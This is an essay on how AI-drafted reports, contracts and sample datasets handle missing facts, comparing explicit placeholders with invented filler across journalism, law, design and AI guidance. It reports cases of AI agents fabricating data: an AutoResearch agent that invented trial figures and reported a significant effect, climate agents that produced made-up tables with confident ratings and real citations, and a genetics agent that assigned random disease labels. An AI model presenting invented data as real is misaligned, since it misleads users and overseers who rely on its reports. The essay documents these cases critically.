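# Explicit placeholders and invented filler in AI-drafted templates and sample documents

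## What a draft can contain where a fact is missing

People often ask AI systems to draft reports, letters, slide decks and contracts before supplying the facts that belong in them. The system can write most of the document anyway, since much of the wording of a report stays the same from one company to the next. Where the draft needs a particular number, name or quotation, the system can leave a visible gap for the user to fill or invent a realistic detail. It can also ask the user first, leave the sentence out, or invent a detail and label it. Journalists, designers and lawyers faced much the same choice long before AI, and some of their habits survive in what AI systems write today.

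Suppose a user asks for a one-page customer report on the third quarter and supplies no data. A report like that would normally give the churn rate, which is the share of customers who left during the period, and it would normally quote a customer. One draft could contain these two sentences:

> Our churn rate for the third quarter was [CHURN RATE, Q3]. One customer told us: [QUOTE FROM CUSTOMER].

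Another draft could contain the same two sentences with the gaps filled. The percentage, the quotation, the customer and her employer are all made up:

> *Made-up version:* Our churn rate for the third quarter was 4.2%. One customer told us: "The new dashboard saves my team a full day every week" (Marta Ellery, Halvern Freight).

Anyone who skims the bracketed draft can see that two tasks remain, while the draft with invented filler looks like a finished report. The user who asked for it may remember supplying no data, but a colleague who receives the page by email has no such memory.

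### Terms

- A *missing fact* is a specific detail that a document needs and the drafter does not have, such as a figure, name, date, quotation or source.
- An *explicit placeholder* is text that is visibly not content and that marks where a missing fact belongs. [CHURN RATE, Q3] is one, and "XX%" would be another.
- *Invented filler* is a realistic but made-up detail in the place of a missing fact, with nothing at that spot to show the invention. The 4.2% and Marta Ellery are invented filler.
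- *Marked filler* is a made-up detail that carries a sign of being made up at the same spot, as in "4.2% (example figure)".
- An *escape* happens when someone publishes, files or uses a document in which nobody replaced the placeholder or the filler.
- An *abstain option* is a permitted value in a form or data schema, such as "insufficient evidence", that lets a model leave a field honestly unanswered. If the customer report were a web form with a compulsory numeric field for churn, a model would have no room for a bracketed note, and only an abstain option would let it avoid giving a number.
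- A *sample dataset* is a made-up table of records for teaching, for testing software or for showing what a chart will look like. A user who wants to try out a churn chart might ask for 200 invented customers.

In these definitions, "at the same spot" excludes a note at the foot of the page saying that all figures are illustrative, because whoever copies the churn sentence into an email leaves the note behind. A figure the drafter had no grounds for writing is invented filler even if it happens to be right, so 4.2% still counts if the company's churn really is 4.2%. The term applies whether the model generated the number as an illustration or as though it were a known fact (the error that AI researchers call hallucination), because the sentence reads the same either way.

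A draft can also mix placeholders and invented filler. If the first version had read "our churn rate fell to [CHURN RATE, Q3]", the placeholder would mark the missing figure, but the word "fell" would be invented. Even the wording above implies that some customer told the company something.

### Who could supply the missing fact

A draft may need facts that only the user knows, such as their company's churn rate. That figure is in the company's own records, and a web search won't find it. A system without access to those records can ask for the figure, leave a placeholder for it, or write a number that is a guess.

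Other facts are public. If the report compared the company's churn with a published industry average, a system with web search could find the average and cite its source. A placeholder would still be honest, but it would leave the user to look up a figure that the system could have found.

Some missing facts do not exist yet. If a user asks for the report in August, the third quarter hasn't ended, so nobody has a churn rate for it. If nobody has interviewed a customer, there is no quotation to find. The user then has to wait or do the interview, but [QUOTE FROM CUSTOMER] doesn't make that clear, because the same placeholder would fit a quotation already in the user's inbox. The drafter often can't tell whether the missing fact exists yet.

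A single form can need all of these. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development's *Standard Tender Documents* (2010), a template for public works that the bank helps to finance, includes a model invitation to bidders. The invitation has gaps for the employer's name, which the client knows; the date an earlier notice appeared on the bank's website, which anyone can check; and the deadline for bids, which does not exist until the client sets it. Beside the gap for the deadline, the bank adds a rule (at least 45 days, with 60 normal and preferable).

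### When an invented figure becomes a false one

A designer testing the layout of the customer report needs a number in the box to see whether the type is too large or the line breaks badly. For that purpose, 4.2% works as well as the true rate, and nobody who looks at the mock-up takes it as a fact about the company. A week later, a manager opens the same file, likes the page and sends it to investors. The unchanged sentence is now a claim about the business, which is false unless the guess happened to be right.

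The use of the document changed, and the text doesn't record that. The signs that 4.2% was a stand-in were all outside the sentence, perhaps in a file name containing "mock-up" or in the chat where the user asked for a sample, so they are lost when someone copies the paragraph elsewhere.

Mitchell (2015), a lawyer building software for standard contracts, describes an exact version of this difficulty in *The Blanks Problem*. He considered how a program might work out which words in a finished contract came from the standard form and which words somebody had typed into a blank. Each character could have come from either place, so a passage of *n* characters fits 2ⁿ possible forms. His example, a one-line definition of "Dollars" as United States dollars, has 29 characters after the defined term and so fits about 537 million forms. For a form of 50 words, the number has 90 digits.

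Mitchell thought that a knowledgeable person could probably reconstruct the likely form by trial and error. Similarly, an experienced reader of the customer report could guess that 4.2% and Marta Ellery were put into slots, but couldn't tell from this whether either value is true.

### Conventions from before AI

Journalists and book editors write "TK", short for "to come", where a draft still lacks something. Benjamin Dreyer, copy chief at Random House, told Vershbow (*In Praise of TK*) that the letters call attention to material that must be added before a book is printed. The spelling is deliberate, because few English words contain "TK" (*latke* and *catkin* are exceptions), whereas a search for "TC" would also find words like *watch* and *kitchen*. A writer can therefore keep writing without stopping to check a figure, and an editor can find every gap later with one search.

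People outside publishing don't know TK, and several of the people Vershbow heard from have to explain it to colleagues in other industries. It also doesn't show what is missing. An editor answering a reader's question in the Chicago Manual of Style's *Manuscript Preparation, Copyediting, and Proofreading* advises against it for that reason. The editor suggests bullets or bold zeros for page numbers that nobody can know yet, and an exact description of what is absent for something like a missing figure. By that standard, "[CHURN RATE, Q3]" is a better marker than "TK". The editor wants any marker to stop the project "in its tracks at some point before publication", which depends on the workflow as well as the wording.

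Lorem ipsum is scrambled Latin, taken from a work by Cicero, that fills mock-ups of pages and websites. It lets a designer judge a typeface or a column width before the real text exists, without readable words to distract anyone. It spread through the transfer sheets that the lettering firm Letraset sold from the 1960s. Richard McClintock, the Latin scholar who traced the text to Cicero, wrote in 1994 that printers had used it since the 1500s, but in 2026 he admitted that the date had been a guess. An English-speaking reader won't mistake lorem ipsum for content, so it counts as an explicit placeholder, though it gives no hint of what should replace it. It is also little help where the design depends on the content, as in a chart, and designers disagree about whether dummy text is useful at all.

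Designers label a stand-in image "for position only", or FPO, until the real one arrives. The stand-in is often a stock photograph. With FPO across it, such a photograph is marked filler, which is realistic but wrong content labelled where it appears.

Contract lawyers use bracketed blanks so that one form can serve many deals. Mitchell distinguishes a blank with a hint inside it, such as "[Company Name]", from a bare "[•]", which lawyers use when the context makes the missing item obvious. The hint is for the lawyers and doesn't appear in the signed contract, so its wording has no legal effect. One hint he tries out, "[SomeCo, Inc.]", is another example of marked filler, since it puts a made-up company name inside brackets. Brackets are also easy to search for. Papertrail, which has released its contract templates publicly, tells users to find every opening bracket and replace each placeholder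 with the right value.

Official templates often suggest a likely value for a missing detail but keep the suggestion out of the clause itself. The World Bank's *Standard Bidding Documents* (2020) leaves a blank for the fee that bidders pay for a set of documents, and a footnote gives US$50 to US$300 as appropriate. The Cabinet Office's *Short Form Contract* (2025), a UK government template for simple purchases, leaves a blank for the cap on a supplier's liability for data protection failures. The guidance suggests £500,000 to £5 million and lists fifteen things for the buyer to weigh before choosing. If the drafters had printed a plausible figure in the template's text instead, a buyer who forgot to choose one could end up bound by it.

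Brackets have their own weakness because lawyers use them for several purposes. In the Cabinet Office template, they also enclose text that the buyer may choose to keep. In *Standard Tender Documents* (2018), a later tender template, they enclose instructions that the drafter must remove before bidders see the document. A search for "[" therefore finds gaps, options and instructions together, and someone has to decide how to handle each one.

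If nobody resolves a placeholder before a contract is signed, a court may have to interpret it. Jackson (2016), in *Contract details*, describes a 2015 English case, *Imperial Chemical Industries v Merit Merrell Technology*, in which the final contract still had square brackets around the name of the body that would appoint an adjudicator. Drafters usually use square brackets to mark text that isn't settled, but because the parties had signed, the judge had to treat the brackets as part of their agreement. He noticed that the contract used ordinary brackets elsewhere and concluded that the square ones were deliberate. He read them to mean that the bracketed body would make the appointment unless the contract named a different one somewhere else. The contract did name another body, so the bracketed one lost the role.

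### Where people disagree

Much of the disagreement over placeholders and invented filler is about factual questions, such as how often each is published by mistake. A bracketed placeholder is easy to see and search for, which suggests that fewer should survive to publication. Known cases are a poor guide to how often each is published, though, because a reader who sees [CHURN RATE, Q3] in a report knows at once that a figure was never filled in, while an invented 4.2% may never be noticed.

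People also differ on how much harm is done when a placeholder or filler reaches the reader unnoticed. A leftover placeholder makes the company look careless but gives the reader no false figure. The filler misinforms the reader about the business and credits a customer with words nobody said. But a placeholder isn't always the less harmful mistake. As the adjudication case shows, one left in a contract can lead to litigation. Comparing the two therefore means multiplying how often each gets through by how much harm it does. If, hypothetically, placeholders got through in five drafts in a hundred and filler in one, filler would still be the worse choice wherever it did more than five times the harm.

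What users want varies with the job. A designer checking a layout has good reason to want a page that looks full. A manager who will send the report out this afternoon is better off with gaps, but may still prefer a draft that looks finished. AI companies train their models partly on people's preferences between answers, so a preference for finished-looking drafts can lead models to produce them routinely.

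Models may not reliably leave a gap where a fact is missing. A model that usually leaves gaps but occasionally invents a fact may be more dangerous than one that always invents. A careful reader who sees nine bracketed gaps on a page has reason to think the model marked everything it lacked, and would then be less likely to check a tenth figure that the model invented.

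## The case for leaving a visible gap

"Our churn rate for the third quarter was [CHURN RATE, Q3]" is an unfinished sentence, so it can't be false. If the drafter fills the gap with an invented 4.2%, it becomes a claim about the company that the drafter has no grounds for making. This is the simplest argument for placeholders, and it would hold even if they had no practical advantages.

A visible gap also matters when people use the draft for calculations. If a spreadsheet formula subtracts last quarter's churn from a cell containing [CHURN RATE, Q3], it returns an error. If the cell contains an invented 4.2%, the formula returns a precise but unfounded result. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an AI agent that made this kind of mistake while pooling the results of published trials. Its web tool reported that one source's figures were in images it couldn't read. The agent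 then made up average weight gains from assumed baselines, ran the statistics, and reported an effect of −2.55 with a p-value of 0.047, just under the usual threshold for significance. Some of its inputs were genuine and it called the step a reconstruction, but the main conclusion rested on invented data.

Gaps are also much easier to find than invented filler. A reader can spot them by eye or list them all with a single search, as editors do with the placeholder "TK". To find invented filler, someone has to check every figure, name and quotation against a source, including the correct ones.

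Placeholders show the user what work remains. A user who sees [QUOTE FROM CUSTOMER] learns that the report needs a quotation, which may not have occurred to them when they requested the report. If the draft instead contains invented praise from a customer named Marta Ellery, they may never realise that somebody has to talk to a real customer.

A gap also makes it clearer who is responsible for a fact. The user can find out the churn rate and the model can't. If the draft has a gap, a person has to type the number in and can answer for it, whereas filler can be published without anyone deciding that it is true. Human drafters divide the work in a similar way. *Legislative drafting a fictional example* (2026), a guide on the UK government's website, describes a lawyer who is responsible for the wording of a clause but sends the first attempt back to the department that wants the law, with a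 covering note full of questions, because only the department can settle the policy.

If a placeholder is left in the final document by mistake, readers recognise it at once and can ask the company for the figure. Journalists seem to take the risk of publishing filler seriously. *Dirty Data in the Newsroom* (2025), an interview study of data journalists, found that they almost never replaced missing data with made-up or estimated values. One participant had estimated values for six days in a year of data. The researchers attribute this reluctance partly to a norm of working only with publishable material and partly to worry about the legal consequences of accidentally publishing stand-in data.

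### What a good placeholder contains

All of these arguments depend on how the placeholder is worded. Here are three that could stand for the same missing churn rate:

| Placeholder | What the person filling it learns | What they still have to work out |
|---|---|---|
| [X] | Something is missing | What it is, for which period, and who has it |
| [STATISTIC NEEDED] | A number is missing | Which number, for which period, and who has it |
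| [CHURN RATE, Q3, FROM BILLING SYSTEM] | Which figure, which quarter, and where to look | Details of the definition, such as whether a customer who paused a subscription counts as lost |

A bare [X] is clear enough in the sentence "Our churn rate for the third quarter was [X]", because the words around it name the figure and the period. Lawyers use a bare "[•]" for the same reason. But a placeholder needs a description when it appears without its sentence, for example in a chart label or in a list of outstanding items that a manager sends round the office. If the list describes each missing item, the manager can send it straight to the people who have the answers. Identical markers also make it easy for a careless "replace all" to fill every gap with the same number.

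*Partial Evidence Bench* (Tallam, 2026) suggests adding a note of which claims depend on the missing information, which even the longest of the three lacks. The benchmark tests whether AI systems notice that their access permissions hide documents they need, and scores how well they report the gap. A vague caveat scores low, while a full report names what is missing, where it is and which claims depend on it. In one example, the visible documents about a company takeover support going ahead with caution, but a restricted annex reveals an uninsured liability that should block the deal. A good report would name the annex and the restricted area that holds it, and warn that the gap affects the recommendation itself. In the churn report, a short note beside the placeholder could read "the paragraph on customer loyalty depends on this figure".

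Adding detail to a placeholder can make it worse, because the detail can be invented too. "FROM BILLING SYSTEM" assumes that the company has a billing system and that it records churn. If the user mentioned one, the pointer saves time, but if the model guessed, a colleague may look in the wrong place. A model that hasn't been told where the figure is kept should probably write only [CHURN RATE, Q3].

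### Who asks for gaps

Some AI developers now publish instructions to this effect. Anthropic's *draft* is a set of instructions for using its Claude models in legal clinics, where law students prepare documents under a supervising lawyer. It tells the model to leave placeholders explicit and "never fill with plausible-sounding invention". Its example is "[FACT NEEDED: client's entry date — get from I-94 or ask client]". The I-94 is the US government's record of a visitor's arrival. People seeking asylum in the US generally have to apply within a year of arriving, so an invented date could make a late application look timely or a timely one look late.

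The model uses a different flag, [VERIFY], for claims it has made that somebody must check, which separates doubtful facts from missing ones. Before the draft goes to the supervisor, the student has to fill each [FACT NEEDED] with verified information or remove the section. Without the option to remove it, a student who couldn't find a fact would have to leave the document unfinished or guess.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5*, a guide for developers, includes a sample prompt for slides, marketing copy and similar drafts. The prompt forbids inventing names, metrics or customer outcomes to make a draft sound stronger. When there is little to cite, the model should write a generic draft with "placeholders or clearly labeled assumptions", so OpenAI accepts marked filler as well as gaps. A sample instruction in *ChatGPT Enterprise*, its guide for office workers, rules out assumptions but doesn't specify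 an alternative: "Do not invent facts. If information is missing, do not make assumptions." A model could follow that instruction by using a placeholder, asking a question or dropping the sentence.

These are prompts for people to copy, and they don't show what the models do without them. OpenAI's later guides have no equivalent rule for drafts. *Using GPT-5.6* calls for "a clear structured failure" when a required result is missing, but only in a sample prompt for workflows that call other software. *Using GPT-6*, in its advice for the newest models, focuses more on getting the model to finish what it can before it asks the user anything. It isn't clear whether OpenAI thinks the newer models no longer need the drafting rule. The GPT-5.6 guide recommends shorter prompts in general, which might be enough to explain the rule's absence.

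### The Earth-science ban on synthetic fallbacks

One research group adopted a similar rule after its own software had made up data. *From FAIR to AWARE* (Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues, 2026) lists 28 incidents from four AI systems that the group built to find and analyse climate and environmental data. One of the four assesses climate risks, and early in its development the group found it producing made-up climatologies (tables of long-term average conditions) and made-up lookup tables. The system gave these a high confidence rating and cited real datasets that the numbers had not come from. It was an internal research system, so the tables appeared in its own results and not in a public release. The citations made the invention harder to catch, because anyone checking whether the cited datasets existed would have found them.

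The group then banned synthetic fallbacks. A tool that can't reach its real source must now return an explicit failure with a low confidence rating and name what is missing. If the churn report worked this way, a failed connection to the billing system would produce a note that the third-quarter churn rate was unavailable, whereas the old design might have produced 4.2% and credited it to the billing system.

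In addition to instructions, the group uses a program that checks the agents' code before it runs. After failed downloads, agents in two of the systems had filled variables named like climate-model output with random numbers. The program now blocks this pattern and has caught real attempts.

The same catalogue shows why a failure has to be explicit. A search for past natural disasters in a coastal city prone to storm surges came back empty because of how the source handled locations. The system reported "no disasters recorded for this location", which a lay reader could easily take to mean that the city was safe. An empty cell is not an explicit placeholder either, because a reader could take a blank or a dash in a table of churn rates to mean zero.

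Kuznetsov and colleagues conclude that "a confident wrong estimate is worse than an acknowledged gap". The incidents they describe make that believable, but they chose those incidents to illustrate kinds of failure and warn readers not to infer rates from them. They also don't compare error rates before and after the ban, so it's hard to tell how much the ban helped.

*GenoMAS* (2025), which describes AI agents that analyse genetic data, makes much the same recommendation. The agent couldn't read the clinical records for two groups of patients. For one group, it marked 40% of the samples at random as having the disease under study and gave every patient a random age between 40 and 80. It logged that the data was synthetic and for testing only, but anyone who received the table without the log could not tell. The researchers want the system to mark the trait as unavailable instead.

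### Bracketed pages and facts the model could have found

A page full of brackets makes it hard to judge how the finished report will read. [CHURN RATE, Q3, FROM BILLING SYSTEM] takes up 37 characters where the real figure might take four, so the detail that makes a placeholder helpful also makes length harder to judge. [QUOTE FROM CUSTOMER] doesn't show whether a testimonial would suit the page. Some users also dislike brackets. Supporters of placeholders can reply that only the missing facts need them, and that the headings and explanations can be finished prose, which is enough to judge the tone of most letters and reports. I doubt that reply works for a sales dashboard or a page of testimonials, where almost everything is a missing fact.

 

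A model may also bracket something it could have looked up, such as a published industry average. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard in *AgentHeal* for web agents that meet paywalls, dead links and other barriers. If the agent can legitimately reach an exact copy of the blocked source, it must use it. If it can reach only another version, such as an earlier release of a dataset, it may answer from that but must declare the difference. It should give no answer only when it can reach neither, and it must then correctly report what blocked it. By that standard, an unnecessary placeholder is a mistake even though it contains nothing false.

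The placeholder rule allows for this, since it applies only to facts still missing after a reasonable search. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 guide has a sample prompt that tells the model to search again when a required fact, date or source is missing. But searching has risks. When Liu and colleagues put barriers in agents' way, average task success fell from 89.4% to 43.7%, and the agents often accepted pages that merely resembled the right source. A wrong figure with a real citation may be harder to spot than a gap, so a model should still leave the placeholder if it finds only a doubtful match.

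### When the words around the gap make the claim

If the user has supplied no data, the word "fell" in "Churn fell by [X]% in the third quarter" is an invention, even though the figure is blank. It is outside the brackets, where a user searching for gaps won't look.

For the user, the sentence works like the question "By what percentage did churn fall?" Linguists would say that this question presupposes, or takes for granted, that churn fell. Anyone who answers it directly, whether with "ten" or "hardly at all," accepts that it did.

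Now suppose that churn rose by 10%, from 4.0% in the second quarter to 4.4% in the third. A careful user will notice and rewrite the sentence. A hurried one may work out the size of the change, type 10 into the gap and publish "Churn fell by 10%", which is false even though both underlying figures were right. Another user may look for a comparison that fits. If churn was 5.0% in the same quarter of the previous year, the user can truthfully write "Churn fell by 12% compared with last year". But the template's wording has then determined the comparison, and the report leaves out the recent rise.

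Other wordings do this less obviously. "Only [X]% of customers left" implies that the figure is low. "Welcome emails reduce churn [SOURCE NEEDED]" is worse, because the claim is complete and only the evidence is missing. It prompts someone to look for a study that supports a conclusion the model made up, and if they delete the bracket, the claim remains.

Sometimes the user supplies the presupposition, for example by asking for "a paragraph on how our churn fell". The user could be wrong, and models often go along with false premises. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026), the open model GPT-OSS 20B, with reasoning turned off, was accurate on 72.7% of false claims at the lowest level of presupposition and 15.5% at the highest. Qwen 3 32B, with reasoning turned on, dropped less, from 78.9% to 52.9%. Both are small models by current standards.

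Challenging every premise is a poor remedy, however. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) found that weak fact-checking makes models reject true premises they can't prove, and argues that most real questions have true premises. A model without access to the company's records can't prove that churn fell, but it seems reasonable for it to accept the user's statement that it did and leave only the amount blank. The draft shouldn't state a direction if the user hasn't given one.

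Usually a neutral sentence is enough: "Churn was [CHURN RATE, Q3], compared with [CHURN RATE, Q2] in the second quarter." The true figures will fit whichever way churn moved. The model could also write "Churn [ROSE / FELL / DID NOT CHANGE]", but then it can't write in the next sentence that the new welcome emails reduced churn.

When the whole argument depends on the result, the model can write a version for each outcome. Some medical researchers do something similar to keep their hopes from influencing how they read a trial. *Statistical analysis plan for the 5-year and 10-year follow-up assessments*, the plan for a trial called FIDELITY, has a statistician give the writing committee results for "group A" and "group B" without revealing which treatment each group had. The committee agrees in writing on every alternative interpretation before anyone reveals the groups and chooses the interpretation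 that applies. The plan in *Prophylactic Antibiotic Regimens In Tumor Surgery (PARITY)* sets out how to read the results if X is the five-day course of antibiotics and how to read them if Y is.

Unlike these committees, which have seen the numbers without the labels, the drafter of the churn report has seen no numbers. But the drafter can still write one paragraph for a rise and another for a fall, and tell the user to delete the wrong one. Four findings with two possible outcomes each would need 16 versions of the report, so this is probably worth doing only for the main finding, with neutral sentences for the rest.

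## The case for realistic filler, and what happens to sample datasets

Some people ask an AI system for a quarterly report because they want to see what a good one looks like before they collect any figures, or because they need sample content while they decide where the charts should go. A page of bracketed placeholders is little use to them, because the missing facts are most of what they wanted to see.

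On a dashboard, a placeholder can spill onto a second line in a tile meant for a short percentage, leaving the designer unsure whether the tile works. Software can't draw a line chart from twelve monthly placeholders because they have no values. With twelve invented rates, the designer can see whether the date labels collide and whether a small rise is visible. Someone preparing slides also needs realistic numbers, since a chart that looks clear on a laptop may be unreadable from the back of a room.

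Mock reports for training depend on their invented figures even more. A trainer who wants new analysts to practise checking figures might write that a company began the quarter with 5,000 customers, lost 240 and so had a churn rate of 4.2%. A trainee who does the division gets 4.8%, and works out that 4.2% would mean 210 lost customers. The exercise needs this error, which the trainer couldn't include if the report only had a placeholder such as [CHURN RATE, Q3].

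A programmer testing a sign-up form needs one email address that the form should accept and another that it should reject. The placeholder "[EMAIL]" works only as the rejected address. If the program sorts customers by start date, the test needs actual dates, including awkward ones such as 29 February. The test checks only how the program handles these values, so it doesn't matter whether a customer in the data, such as Marta Ellery, exists.

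### The designers' argument over lorem ipsum

Web designers were arguing about stand-in content long before language models could write it. Signal v. Noise's *"Getting Real" design tip* (2005), a post on the blog of the software company 37signals, told designers to stop using lorem ipsum because it turns text into a shape on the page. It recommended filling mock-ups with real, relevant words and typing them in by hand, even entering passwords twice, because a designer who pastes garbage into a long form never finds out how tedious it is to fill in.

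Kyle Fiedler took the same side in Smashing Magazine's *Lorem Ipsum is Killing Your Designs* (2010). He wrote that laying out a page around scrambled Latin is "dressing your king before you know his size". Whoever writes the text afterwards pads it to fill the space. Fiedler wanted clients to provide at least a rough draft before the design began. He also suggested that designers without a draft could write their own text, which is the closest his article comes to describing what an AI system does. After readers objected, he said he probably should have cut that advice.

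McGrane's *In Defense of Lorem Ipsum* (2010) replied that clients read whatever they can read. She had to tell a client to ignore the Latin only once, whereas draft text brought confused questions at every meeting. Sometimes people at the client who had missed the review sessions saw her mock-ups and phoned her, angry about the "wrong" content. They had mistaken stand-in text for the real thing, which is the risk of realistic filler. She also found lorem ipsum useful for showing which blocks of a page would later come from a database. Hoekman's *Stop banning Lorem Ipsum* also defended it, answering the copywriter John McGarvey's complaint that clients can't give a solid sign-off to a design full of nonsense.

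Many critics of lorem ipsum also dislike tidy fakes, so they support invented filler less than they first appear to. Luke Wroblewski, whom McGrane quotes, warned that fake data produces a nice-looking layout that can break under real activity. Marco Arment, quoted in Ignore the Code's *Lorem Ipsum* (2013), said much the same of Facebook Home, a replacement for the Android home screen. He thought its designers had planned for "optimal input" and had not considered how people would really use it.

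In *Design with Difficult Data*, an article in the web magazine A List Apart, Garrity (2018) agrees with his colleague Daniel Burka that a fake graph should contain realistic data, but thinks that even real data is too easy a test for names, titles and photographs. He recommends looking for the worst cases. On one project, he and a client went through the full archive of item titles and found that they ranged from 8 characters to more than 320, although only a handful had more than 80. They designed for 80 and shortened the longer ones. For a stand-in name, he uses that of the guitarist Nuno Duarte Gil Mendes Bettencourt because it is long.

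The customer in the made-up churn report is poor test data by Garrity's standard. "Marta Ellery" is short and has no accents, and "Halvern Freight" will fit in almost any box. A user testing a layout should probably ask for a customer with a four-part name, a quarter with no data and a churn rate of 100%. If asked only for something realistic, a model may return values that don't expose layout problems.

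All of these designers argue from experience with clients, and none compares finished sites. But the two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. McGrane often shows draft text herself, and Hypermatic, which sells a tool for filling mock-ups with believable text, admits that people start to assume such text is final. It advises keeping the realistic content and labeling it more clearly.

### When a made-up figure is not a lie

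If a user asks for a sample report with made-up figures and gets one, nobody has lied. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, distinguishes between sincere and performative assertions. A sincere assertion is a real claim that something is true. An assertion is performative if "both speakers know" that it doesn't directly express the views of whoever makes it. The honesty rules, which are strict enough to forbid white lies, apply only to sincere assertions. Anthropic's examples of performative assertions include persuasive essays and role-play. Sample reports aren't on the list, but an invented figure such as 4.2% in a sample the user asked for seems to be performative too.

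The definition requires *both* speakers to know, so the wording of the request matters. A user who types "show me a sample third-quarter report" knows that the figures will be invented, but one who types "write our third-quarter report" may not. A few years ago, that second user could have reasoned that a chatbot with no data must have made the number up. Many systems can now search a company's files, so the user might reasonably think that 4.2% came from there. The user would then not know the figure was invented, and it would no longer count as performative. The argument for realistic filler is therefore much stronger for samples than for drafts.

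When the manager sends the sample page to investors, who weren't part of the conversation, a defender of filler can say that the model told its user nothing false and that the manager made the false claim by presenting the page as the company's report. Anthropic's text supports the first point, since its honesty principles cover only the model's own assertions. It covers effects on other people under avoiding harm, where the company says it doesn't want its models to produce deceptive or harmful documents and asks them to weigh how likely a harm is, how severe it would be, and how directly the model would cause it. A sample report that looks ready to send to investors does worse on those criteria than a mock-up of a button, even if both are equally honest.

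The shared understanding can fail even if no one forwards the file. Someone who asked for a sample in August may replace some of the figures, reopen the file in November, and no longer remember which ones they replaced.

### Why brackets don't work in a sample dataset

A letter with six bracketed placeholders is still mostly written, but replacing every value in a customer table with a placeholder leaves no sample data. Here is a sample dataset with five rows.

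*Made-up data:*

| Customer | Plan | Support tickets | Left in Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Basic | 6 | Yes |
| C2 | Basic | 4 | Yes |
| C3 | Basic | 2 | No |
| C4 | Pro | 2 | No |
| C5 | Pro | 1 | No |

In the bracketed version, every row would read [CUSTOMER], [PLAN], [TICKETS], [YES/NO]. Suppose a student wants to practise three ordinary tasks. The second is a join, which combines two tables by matching a column they share. Here it matches each customer's plan to a price list, with Basic at £20 a month and Pro at £50.

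| Task | Result with invented values | Result with brackets |
|---|---|---|
| Find the mean number of tickets | 15 ÷ 5 = 3 | An error, because the column has no numbers |
| Join the customers to the price list and find the fees lost | £40 of £160 a month, or 25% | No plan matches a price |
| Chart the mean number of tickets for customers who left and who stayed | Two bars, at 5 and about 1.7 | No bars |

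Unlike the first table, the join shows that although two of the five customers (40%) left, the company lost only 25% of its fees, because both were on the cheaper plan. Brackets can make a join go wrong without an error. If the two rows of the price list also contained [PLAN], the software would match each of the five customers to both rows and return ten rows with no usable prices.

This is consistent with the ban on synthetic fallbacks that Kuznetsov and colleagues imposed on their climate software. Their users had asked about real places, so an invented table was a wrong answer, whereas someone learning to do a join has asked for an invented table.

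### How a planted pattern comes to look like a finding

To make a larger version with 200 customers, a person or a model would usually write a short program. The program first needs a type for each column: a unique code for the customer, one of two plan names, a whole number for the tickets, and a yes or no for leaving. It then needs a distribution for each column, which says how common each value should be. For example, 60% of customers might be on Basic, and the tickets might follow a Poisson distribution (a standard one for counts) with a mean of 2.

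If the program drew every column separately, customers who left would have about as many tickets as customers who stayed, and a class on churn would have nothing to discover. The author therefore plants a relationship. One common way is to calculate each customer's chance of leaving, *p*, from their number of tickets, *t*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − 0.5*t*))

A customer with no tickets then has a 5% chance of leaving, one with two tickets has a 12% chance, and one with six has a 50% chance. For each customer, the program randomly picks "Yes" or "No", using that chance as the probability of "Yes". On average, about 14% of the customers leave.

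The author also sets a random seed, a starting number for the program's random draws. With the same seed, the program produces the same 200 customers every time, so thirty students can compare answers and a programmer can repeat a failed test.

An analyst who receives the table without the program could run a logistic regression, the usual method for a yes-or-no outcome. It would give a slope near 0.5 for tickets, usually with a p-value well under 0.05, and the analyst could write that each extra support ticket raises the odds of leaving by about 65%. The calculation would be correct, and the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of the random draws, because someone typed 0.5 into the program. But no test on the table can show whether the data came from real customers or from code.

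The author's omissions can also look like findings. The program doesn't link a customer's plan to their chance of leaving, so the analyst will probably conclude that the plan makes little difference.

Language models can also write the rows directly, without a program. With no seed or formula, nobody has a list of the patterns the model put in. The rows may still show unhappy customers leaving, because most writing about churn would lead anyone to expect that. An analysis would then seem to confirm what its readers already believed, giving them less reason to ask where the data came from.

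### Kaggle data in medical research

Alexander Gibson, a doctoral student in Australia, was looking for data to build clinical prediction models, which estimate a patient's risk of a disease or a bad outcome. He found plenty on Kaggle, a Google-owned website where users share datasets, but no information about where it came from. His search, described in Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes*, led to a study of two of the datasets.

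Gibson, White and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, checked the two datasets, one on stroke and one on diabetes, against nine items about the origin of data in TRIPOD+AI, a checklist for reporting prediction models. QUT (2026), the Queensland university where Gibson works, gives the score as zero out of nine. The tables also looked wrong, with thousands of duplicated patient records and very few missing values, whereas real clinical data usually has many. Duplicates can make a model look better than it is, because the same record may appear in both the training and test data.

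Gibson and colleagues found 125 published studies that built prediction models on these datasets. Eighty-six review articles and one patent for a medical device cited the models. According to The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*, 67% of the stroke articles and 80% of the diabetes articles made practical recommendations, and two stroke calculators were still online.

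The researchers also found evidence that doctors had used three of the models. That evidence may be little more than the articles' own statements. Retraction Watch mentions one article about a planned use in an Indonesian hospital, one that claimed a successful diagnosis and one about a local heart clinic. None of the coverage identifies a patient harmed by a model.

These may not be sample datasets. Gibson and colleagues couldn't verify that the records were authentic, but they didn't show that anyone had made them up. A Kaggle spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the two datasets broke no rules and that synthetic data was legitimate on the site for benchmarking and development, though not as primary evidence for medical research. The study does establish that researchers used the datasets in more than a hundred papers without being able to tell whether the records were real.

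The origin of the stroke data was missing, and some of them invented one. Different articles attributed the same table to clinics in Bangladesh, to clinical volunteers and to electronic health records from the consultancy McKinsey. Adrian Barnett, Gibson's supervisor, says most of these authors are "clearly lying", because they name different sources for one dataset. A sentence saying that the origin was unknown would have been as good as a placeholder, and might have made a reviewer pause. It might also have made no difference, since one article said this information was missing and its authors still made clinical recommendations.

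Repeated use made the data look more respectable. When Gibson and Barnett questioned one paper on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research, an author replied with a list of 25 other articles that had used the same dataset. The journal retracted that paper in April 2026, and QUT counted seven retractions by July. Barnett describes the review articles as a kind of laundering, because few readers of a review go back to the original data. *The most efficient machine learning algorithms in stroke prediction*, a systematic review, covers ten articles that used Kaggle data and three that used electronic health records, although the count doesn't separate good Kaggle datasets from bad ones.

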